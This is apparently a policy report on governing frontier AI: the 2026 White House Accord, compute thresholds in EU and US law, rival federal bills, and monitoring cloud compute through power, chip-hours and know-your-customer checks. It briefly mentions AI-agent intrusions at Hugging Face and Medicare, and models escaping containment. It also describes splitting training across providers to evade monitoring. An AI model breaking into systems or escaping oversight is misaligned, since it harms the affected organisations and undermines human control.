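The administration responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Biden had obtained similar voluntary commitments from seven companies in 2023. The Accord has no legal force, and in November ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.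 An outside auditor could still be useful because it would see records that governments do not, but a company could dismiss the auditor or leave the Accord without penalty.

Democrats won new majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November elections. They took at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In one exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. The new majorities take office in January and have promised investigations and laws.

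Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and, if every member votes, as many as 31 House Republicans. A federal law before 2029 will therefore probably need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

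Some bills have support from both parties. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, singles out the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in June 2026. The bill would require incident reports and independent audits. His Democratic partner on it, Lori Trahan, has since rewritten parts so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues relay a report that she may go ahead without him. They also describe some incoming committee leaders who oppose a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. Even a Congress that clearly wants to act could therefore lose months deciding who is in charge.

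Investigations face fewer obstacles than laws, because a committee chair can demand documents and testimony without the president's consent. The elections may therefore give Washington more up-to-date information well before they lead to any new rules.

### The case for waiting

Legislators also have good reasons to take their time. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that an early law may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave serious risks unaddressed for years. A bad law is hard to remove because companies organise themselves around it, agency staff build careers on it, and repeal needs another majority.

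The history of the EU's AI Act supports the worry that oversight falls behind. If the Act had passed as the Commission first proposed it in 2021, it would have placed no specific duties on the developers of the models that became most important two years later. The training-compute threshold set in 2023 came before developers shifted much of their effort to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which weakened the connection between training compute and capability. Lawmakers could not easily have foreseen how soon that would happen.

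Colorado gained very little by legislating early. It passed a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024, postponed it, and replaced it with a much narrower one in May 2026, before the original had taken effect. Businesses had spent two years preparing for duties that never applied. Supporters of the original law blame industry lobbying for its defeat, while opponents think legislators corrected a mistake in time.

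Governments can also use existing laws. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition authority, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Australian law prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and the government's taskforce is considering whether the Medicare break-in was an offence. The Commerce Department's action against Mythos and Fable shows that an existing power can halt a frontier model within days.

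These powers exist, but they don't fit the problem well. The FTC mostly acts against deceptive or unfair conduct after it has occurred, so someone has to discover that conduct first. Criminal liability usually depends on what a person intended, and OpenAI's staff had only meant to run a test. The Australian taskforce is therefore also reviewing whether the law suits a world with capable AI agents. Export controls work quickly, but the decision in June depended on a contest among advisers, with no published standard that a company could have met in advance.

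Legislatures have also acted faster than the complaint about lag implies. Three American states and the EU have adopted laws on frontier models within four years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Congress did not create a national system of car-safety standards until 1966, 58 years after Ford introduced the Model T. The AI Office has moved quickly too. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates those requests to 24 August, about three weeks after the office gained the power to send them.

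The comparison with cars shows how quickly legislators act relative to other legislators, but claim 3 is about whether they keep up with the technology. Unlike AI, cars did not become several times more powerful every year, so a legislature could respond to AI faster than any legislature has responded to a technology before and still fall further behind.

The case for waiting is also weaker where making law takes longest. Suppose convincing evidence of a serious danger appears in January 2027 and legislators start work only then. At the pace of SB 53, a law would be in force by January 2028. If they needed 32 months, the law would not be in force until September 2029, and at the same growth rates as before, compute would have increased between 19- and 73-fold over those 32 months. A legislature that can act within a year therefore loses little by waiting for better evidence, while the EU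 or a divided Congress loses much more, even though both are as likely as any other legislature to write a poor rule if they hurry.

Ziosi and co-authors therefore favour laws that help the state collect evidence, and give SB 53 as an example. It lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they do, and gives public bodies some means of checking. A mistake in such a law does less harm than a mistake in a detailed technical standard, and the state can use what it learns to improve the next law. This seems the best available answer to the dilemma, at least for risks that build up gradually enough to leave evidence before they cause a disaster.

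Disclosure requirements put more weight on the agencies, which have to read the disclosures and find out whether they are true. OpenAI could not have disclosed the Medicare break-in in July, because its security team had not yet found it. An inspector who relied on the company's reports would not have known about it either. An agency would need its own access to the records of internal tests and enough skilled people to search them, which costs far less than new data centres but more than the United States currently spends.

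## Compute thresholds in law

A law that makes AI companies disclose what they are doing has to define which companies it covers. The European Union, California and New York do this largely with a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The US government did the same for about fifteen months. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour training compute because it reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data in one figure, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

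### From an estimate to a legal duty

In the EU, a developer planning a large pre-training run estimates beforehand how much compute the finished model will have used. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission of the estimate and explain the calculation. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep track of the total in case later training raises it above the threshold.

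A model above the AI Act's compute threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Developers may count operations or work from chips and time. For the second method, the Commission puts the H100's peak speed at 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s therefore perform

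100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

These chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 3 days and 10^26 in about 29. In two weeks they would reach 4.8 × 10^25, so a developer that made its estimate just before starting could notify the Commission on time when the model was already at nearly five times the threshold. The developer does not need permission and can keep training in the meantime. Companies reserve this many chips well in advance, so the Commission could learn of the run much earlier by asking for the estimate when the chips are reserved.

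A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to prove this itself, for instance with test results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer cannot use its safeguards as grounds for exemption, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of complying with the duties.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, test results and the number of users. This power matters because capable models can fall below any fixed threshold, but the Commission has to find out about such a model before it can designate it.

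### What each law requires

| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or of models the Commission designates | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report critical incidents |
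| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | Similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The very largest developers | California's and New York's transparency duties, plus outside audits |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government |

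The EU also has a lower threshold, at 10^23 FLOP. The Commission takes this amount of training compute, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of such models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The threshold is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is outside the rules, because it can perform only a narrow set of tasks. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model is classed as a systemic risk, as models above 10^25 FLOP normally are.

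SB 53 requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish basic information when releasing it. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting their affiliates, must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These larger developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which public reports on released models would miss.

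California normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while New York gives them 72 hours. The shorter deadline helps only with events that the law defines as incidents. Most of California's categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could fall outside them.

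The penalties also differ. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $3 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The American laws depend more on companies' concern for their reputation.

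Illinois has gone further than the other states in checking what companies publish. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that SB 315 requires outside auditors to verify that developers follow their own safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, which suggests they don't expect it to burden them much. A company whose policy promises very little could still pass the audit.

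*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors also compare a company's practices with outside standards and examine models it uses only internally. It describes four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to current best practice. The paper recommends the second, which gives auditors more access to confidential information, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper describes the top two levels as infeasible for now. A law requiring audits therefore cannot yet guarantee that auditors would detect a determined attempt to mislead them.

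Other states may adopt similar rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and finds that published safety frameworks are becoming the common core of frontier AI law.

The federal order of 2023 was narrower than any of these laws. It mainly required companies to tell the government what they were training or planned to train, how they protected their models from theft, and how the models had performed in safety tests. It set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, on the view that a specialised model could be dangerous at a smaller scale. The duty to share test results has also ended, as the Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026) noted, and no federal law has replaced it.

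### What counts towards the total

Whether a model is above a threshold depends on what compute the developer has to count. The EU counts compute cumulatively, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. It can leave out safety testing and failed experiments, even when the experiments taught its staff something useful. Leaving out safety testing is sensible, since a developer near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less.

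The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes to be accurate within 30 per cent. A model that actually used 10^25 FLOP could therefore have an estimate anywhere from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25, and an honest developer with an estimate in that range could place the model on the wrong side of the threshold. This margin is narrower than the threefold margin on Epoch AI's best outside estimates, but the Commission depends on the developer to report in good faith.

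The European Commission normally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the full model on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning rarely uses close to that much compute. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says that companies will cross this threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

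If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about a quarter of the normal limit. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make other companies more likely to become liable when they adapt its model.

The rule is a sensible way to spare small businesses, but it measures the size of a change better than its danger. Removing a model's safeguards may take far less compute than teaching it a new language. California's law counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its 10^26 threshold. The law could therefore be read to cover a start-up that makes small changes to a very large open model, although the revenue test would exempt it from the heavier duties.

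None of these laws counts inference compute. As Ansari points out, a developer can give a model more time to reason after release without using any more training compute, so the change would not count toward the thresholds. This gap is smaller for models already above the European threshold, because their developers have to keep assessing risks for as long as the models are in use. The developer of a model below the threshold has no such duty unless the Commission designates the model.

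Adding inference compute to the training total would make a model's count rise every day it is used, even if its abilities never changed. The count would eventually depend more on how many people use the model than on what it can do. A better rule would require a new assessment when a developer substantially increases how long its model can work on a single task.

### Raising or lowering the number

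Legislators expected the EU's threshold to change. *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's preamble, calls it an initial threshold and says it should be adjusted as methods and hardware improve. The Commission can adjust it through a delegated act, without a full new law, though the European Parliament or the member states can object. The version of the law on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, dated 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25.

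France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had still not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). If forty models passed it, the AI Office would have about one safety specialist per model.

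Only California's legislature can change the state's compute threshold, but SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year from 2027. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks", so even a yearly review could fall well behind.

Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on what the law is for. If it is meant to cover the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as those models use more compute. When EU legislators chose 10^25 FLOP, it was about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Half of the largest known training run in mid-2026 would be about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the law is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as better methods reduce the compute needed for that ability. If algorithmic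 progress has cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year since March 2023, a model as capable as GPT-4 would have needed only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by mid-2026, which is 1/500 of the threshold for covering the most advanced models.

The EU has mostly chosen the first aim. It defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level is not fixed. California defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, a standard that does not change as the frontier moves, but its law covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. If developers can build models with catastrophic abilities using less compute, more of those models will fall outside the law unless the legislature lowers the threshold.

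Raising the compute threshold also gives smaller developers only temporary relief if their training runs keep getting larger. A developer whose training compute grows 5-fold a year will go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months, and one whose compute grows 3-fold a year will take about 25 months. A law meant to exempt small companies permanently needs to consider company size as well as compute.

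### Revenue, spending and measured capability

Legislators have several other ways to choose whom to cover, and each misses somebody.

| Test | When the developer knows the result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Dangerous models that needed little compute |
| Annual revenue | When the year's accounts are ready | Well-funded companies that sell little |
| Research spending | When the budget or accounts are ready | Small companies with one dangerous model |
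| Measured capability | After testing | Abilities that the tests fail to find |

Revenue is easy to check, since companies already keep audited accounts, and a company with $500 million a year can afford lawyers and safety staff. But investors may put billions of dollars into an AI developer before it earns much revenue. A test based on research spending would cover that developer, though accountants would have to decide what counts as AI research.

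These tests apply to a company as a whole, so they can still cover it after it changes how it builds models. A law that covered all of OpenAI's leading models because of the company's size would include GPT-5, even though it reportedly used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Such a law could also cover models the company uses internally and never releases. Its main weakness is that it would not cover a small company with a dangerous model, and such companies become more likely as training gets cheaper.

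Measured capability is closest to what legislators care about. The EU already treats it as the underlying standard, with compute as a shortcut, but the Commission has not yet settled how to test for it. According to LexisNexis, the Commission made work on criteria for systemic risk a lower priority for 2026. Until it has usable criteria, compute will remain the only simple way for European developers to know in advance that they are covered.

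LawAI, a legal think tank, calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" in its comments on a draft report to California's governor. It recommends combining them with capability tests, exemptions and different levels of duties. It also asks how well a definition tracks risk, resists evasion and stays clear and flexible. A definition based on compute is clear but tracks risk poorly.

That makes a threshold much more useful as a first filter than as a measure of risk. A filter can be wrong about some models as long as mistakes are easy to correct. If it catches a harmless model, the developer should only have to submit a notification and perhaps do some testing. If it misses a dangerous one, someone needs the power to add it. EU law allows both kinds of correction, although a developer that contests its status has to keep meeting the full duties until the Commission decides. SB 53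 has no procedure for adding a model below 10^26 FLOP, however badly it performs in safety tests. Ziosi and co-authors list which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

### The dispute over federal bills

Congress is considering similar choices. In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it had given some lawmakers a draft federal bill. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and would have 72 hours to tell the department if they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

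David Sacks objected to the draft's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Sacks, a technology investor, was President Trump's adviser on AI until March (Freedom Bunker, *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet*, 2026). He said in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

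A law that relies on a fixed compute threshold alone could come to cover many more companies as computing gets cheaper. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100 hours. At $3 an hour, a price chosen for illustration, that costs about $21 million. If a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power each year, the cost will fall below $6 million in five years, which many start-ups could pay. Reaching a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $210 million at the same $3 price, but that too would become affordable to many more companies in time.

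Anthropic's policy framework, published in June, deals with this by adding a company-size test. It would cover developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Very few start-ups would meet either condition. Baker Botts attributes this test to the framework, not the draft bill, so Sacks's warning depends on whether the bill includes it. If it does, most of Silicon Valley would be exempt however cheap training became.

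The exemption could cover a company that spends $210 million on a training run above 10^26 FLOP, since that company could still be well under both financial limits. Supporters of broad coverage would want it to test its model for dangerous abilities, while Sacks would consider it too small to be worth covering. They disagree partly about whether the law should apply to the most advanced models at any given time or to all models above a fixed level of danger, and no numerical threshold will settle that question.

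The main rival in the House is Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, it would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The bill has three categories of developer, so it can place different duties on companies of different sizes. An earlier House draft had two categories and applied a revenue test even to "frontier developers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. FRONTIER's broadest category has no revenue test, so it would cover start-ups that crossed the 10^26 threshold. Over time, the bill could therefore cover more small companies than a 10^25 threshold combined with Anthropic's financial test.

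The bills also differ in what the government could do about a dangerous model. FRONTIER would give it emergency authority to halt deployment. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The department would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophic harm, which California's law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

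In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that these limits are far too high. He points out that the attack on Hugging Face did not cause $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths, and says such an incident would trigger nothing. That last claim seems too strong. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks out of containment and reaches outside systems. A court could also act on the risk of future harm, but the department would have to convince the judge that the risk was imminent and very large, which could be hard within days of an incident.

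Mowshowitz is more persuasive about who would supply the evidence. Developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, and the government might have no other source of information from inside the company. The payment could not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Cimino says Anthropic is still looking for ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

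Both bills would override some state laws. FRONTIER would override them for three functions and leave states free to regulate how companies deploy AI. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though Cimino says the company will revise that part to leave states a larger role. If Congress passed the draft as written, the audits in Illinois would probably be at risk, and developers would instead answer to evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Any federal threshold may therefore change considerably before it becomes law.

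## Monitoring data centres and cloud providers

A compute threshold works only if developers report their training runs honestly, or if somebody else can notice when they don't. Several organisations could notice: the local authority that approves the data centre, the utility that meters its power, and the company that owns the chips and bills their users.

| Signal | Who has it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
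|---|---|---|---|
| Building permits | Local authority, often the public | Location and planned size, before the site opens | Which chips go in and who uses them |
| Satellite and infrared images | Anyone who obtains them | Progress of construction, cooling equipment, heat | The same |
| Power draw | Utility, site operator | Roughly how many chips could be running | What the chips are doing |
| Chip-hours | Chip owner | The most compute a customer can have used | Whether it went into one model or many |
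| Network layout and traffic | Chip owner | Which chips worked on the same job | What the job produced |
| Customer identity | Chip owner | Who signed the contract | Who is behind a front company |
| Code and data | The customer | What the customer trained | Little |

### What outsiders can see

Planning documents are usually the first evidence of a new site, sometimes years before it opens. The applicant may be an unfamiliar subsidiary, and the future tenant may not have signed a lease. Satellite images later show construction progress and the amount of cooling equipment installed, which roughly indicates how much power the site can use. Ansari notes that infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But neither planning documents nor images would have shown that xAI had rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

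Power is the most informative of the outside signals, because it limits how many chips a site can run. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the servers, networking and cooling is included. A 50-megawatt site can therefore run

50,000 kW / 1.4 kW ≈ 36,000 chips.

At 40 per cent utilisation, they perform about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, enough to pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 8 days and California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 81 days.

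An outsider who knows only a data centre's power capacity has to guess which type of chip it uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres had about 2 kilowatts of capacity per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and about 1.1 two years later. At those rates, 50 megawatts could support 25,000 to 45,000 H100-equivalents, and the training run to 10^26 FLOP could take 65 to 117 days. This range is narrow enough for a regulator to identify which sites could train a frontier model in a few months.

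It is hard to tell from a data centre's power use whether anyone is training an AI model there. Large training runs draw high, steady power, but so does cryptocurrency mining, and Ansari lists climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling as other work that power readings alone cannot separate from AI training. Smaller runs are barely noticeable. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew an average of 150 kilowatts (about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day), which would be lost in the ordinary fluctuations of a 50-megawatt site.

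As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study that measured how often power-based detection would mistake other work for AI training. Researchers have built classifiers that recognise high-performance computing jobs from power draw alone, with accuracy of around 95 per cent in tests. But that figure does not give the false-positive rate, and a utility's meter records the combined power draw of every job in the building. Until someone measures the false-positive rate under realistic conditions, a power reading is better used to prompt questions to a site's operator than to justify a fine.

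### What the chip owner can see

Cloud providers know far more. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed six providers, large and small, and found that they often already collect detailed data on how customers use their hardware, to run their services more efficiently. Providers also need to know how many chips each customer has used, and for how long, to bill them.

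Chip-hours put a ceiling on what a customer can have trained. Even at the H100's full 16-bit speed, 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 / (989 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 28 million chip-hours,

and at 40 per cent utilisation it takes about 70 million. The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the absolute minimum is about 14 million. A provider can be sure that a customer who used 5 million H100-hours did not train a model of that size on its machines. It cannot be sure that a customer who used 80 million did, because the customer may have trained dozens of smaller models or answered users' questions all year.

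To narrow this down, the provider can look at how the chips worked together. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Those signs are probably less reliable now, because much of the work in reinforcement learning looks like inference, and an agent that practises using online tools needs an outside connection.

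Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95 per cent accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that a 5 per cent error rate may still be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government. The share of flags that are false depends on how many of the checked jobs are innocent. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which ten are frontier training runs, and its classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of each kind. On average it will flag 9.5 of the ten and 49.5 of the rest, so about five flags in six will be false. If the provider first uses chip-hours to rule out jobs too small to matter, leaving the ten training runs and ten other jobs, 95 per cent of the flags will be right.

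Heim and colleagues suggest an order of work that uses this filter:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently.
2. It verifies the identity of any customer who wants one.
3. The customer declares what the chips are for.
4. The provider compares the declaration with the pattern of use, and investigates if the two don't match or the classifier is unsure.

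The filter cannot pick out small specialised models. President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological-sequence models. A training run of that size takes only about 70,000 H100-hours, or two hours on the 50-megawatt site, and a provider that cannot see the training data cannot tell whether it is DNA or English text.

A customer can also disguise a large run, though this usually slows it down. Ansari found no systematic test of how well classifiers work when customers try to evade them. Spreading training across many sites or providers weakens all these signals.

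Customers have good reason to object to providers going further and reading their code and data, which contain trade secrets and often personal information. Providers normally promise not to look, and some sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware blocks the provider's access. The same hardware might eventually let a customer prove a single fact, such as which safety test it ran, without disclosing anything else, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues described this as unproven in commercial use.

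Chip-hours and network traffic are less sensitive, but they can still reveal when a developer is training its next model and how large that model will be. Google, for instance, rents chips to its competitor Anthropic. Google already has Anthropic's billing data, so a monitoring rule need not give it much new information, but a duty to analyse the data would give it a reason to look more closely. A well-designed rule would forbid the staff who analyse the data from sharing it with the staff who build models.

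### Registering large clusters

A register of large clusters avoids most of these privacy problems because it lists machines and their owners but not customers. The United States briefly had the legal basis for one. Under the 2023 order, companies had to report the existence and location of any cluster they owned or were building if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

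That limit of 10^20 operations per second was high, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 50,000 in 8-bit. The 36,000 chips on the 50-megawatt site would not have had to be registered in either case, although in 81 days they could train a model large enough that its developer would have to report it under the same order. To include every cluster that can reach 10^26 FLOP within 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the limit would have to be about 3 × 10^19 operations per second, or a third as high.

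Registration would give a regulator a list of cluster owners to question, including companies that train models on their own chips and have no cloud provider, though it would not show who is using a cluster or for what. It would also give the government a total for registered computing power, against which it could check developers' claims. If a developer said it had trained nothing above the threshold, a regulator could ask what its registered clusters had been used for.

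### Know-your-customer rules

Banks have long had to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed the same requirements for companies that rent out AI chips. One aim was to close a gap in export controls, since Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy.

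Their scheme would apply from a threshold of about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, and governments would review that threshold regularly. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and begin its checks before the customer reached the threshold. It would verify the company's registration, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls it or holds at least 25 per cent of it. It would ask what the compute was for and watch for use that didn't fit the answer. It would report to the authorities any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government, for instance because the source of their money was unclear. Unlike a seller of chips, the provider could also cut a customer off at any time.

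The obvious way to evade such a rule is to split the work among providers. Banks in the United States have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by making several smaller transactions until Congress made that a crime. A developer could rent 36,000 H100s for 27 days from each of three providers in turn. Each provider would see only about 3.3 × 10^25 of the 10^26 FLOP total. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. Each provider would then see a customer running at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, fast enough to reach 10^26 FLOP within three months, and could ask the customer about it.

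Sharing information between rival providers would be more reliable, but Egan and Heim point out that American competition law may restrict it. They recommend official guidance on what companies may share. Alternatively, each provider could report to the government, which could add up the totals.

Banking also shows how much reporting rules depend on enforcement. American regulators did not enforce theirs from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. But enforcement costs money. The Treasury's financial crimes unit had funding for 350 staff in 2024 and a budget of $229 million, about 23 times that of the American center that tests AI models. Financial companies in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022. A scheme for AI chips would cost far less because it would cover far fewer customers. Egan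 and Heim expected a GPT-4-sized threshold to apply to only a handful of models at first, but that number grows as compute gets cheaper.

A rule for cloud customers would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which together use a little under half of the compute held by the five largest developers. It would mostly not cover Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which mainly use their own companies' chips. Egan and Heim, and later Heim and colleagues, argued for including in-house compute, but each company would then be checking itself. A regulator would need direct access to these three developers' records or an outside auditor.

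### The Commerce Department's proposal

The American government came closest to adopting such rules in January 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed them in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal grew out of an order President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. President Biden's 2023 order added AI training to the plan.

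Under the proposal, American providers of computing infrastructure would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. They would also have to report to the department when they knew of a transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. This reporting duty applied only if a provider had "knowledge" of the transaction, so a provider that asked its customers few questions might have had little to report.

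The rule was very broad because it combined the two aims. To catch hackers, it had to cover cheap servers useless for training a frontier model. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, it also covered content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, and domain name services. Existing checks were often slight. In an earlier consultation, companies told the department that they normally required an email address and a means of payment, and some doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers.

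The rule would have burdened small providers most, since much of the work is the same whatever the size of the company. The department estimated that a manager would need about two weeks to design an identification programme, three weeks to explain the requirements to foreign resellers, and between half a week and two weeks for each update. Checking individual customers would take additional time. The department promised to take a provider's size and risk into account and offered exemptions to companies with good security practices. A scheme limited to customers who rent thousands of AI chips would not affect most small providers. Microsoft, which could easily afford the checks, had called for such a scheme.

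Some companies also warned that foreign customers would leave for providers in other countries. That risk is real for ordinary servers, which are available almost everywhere, but smaller for the largest training runs as long as American companies own most of the world's AI chips.

The proposal relied on emergency economic powers aimed at foreign threats, so an American company could have rented the same chips without its provider having to report anything. American developers were supposed to report their own large training runs under a different law, the Defense Production Act. Heim and colleagues also found no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later. Congress would probably have to pass a law to extend the checks to all customers and require providers to refuse such training.

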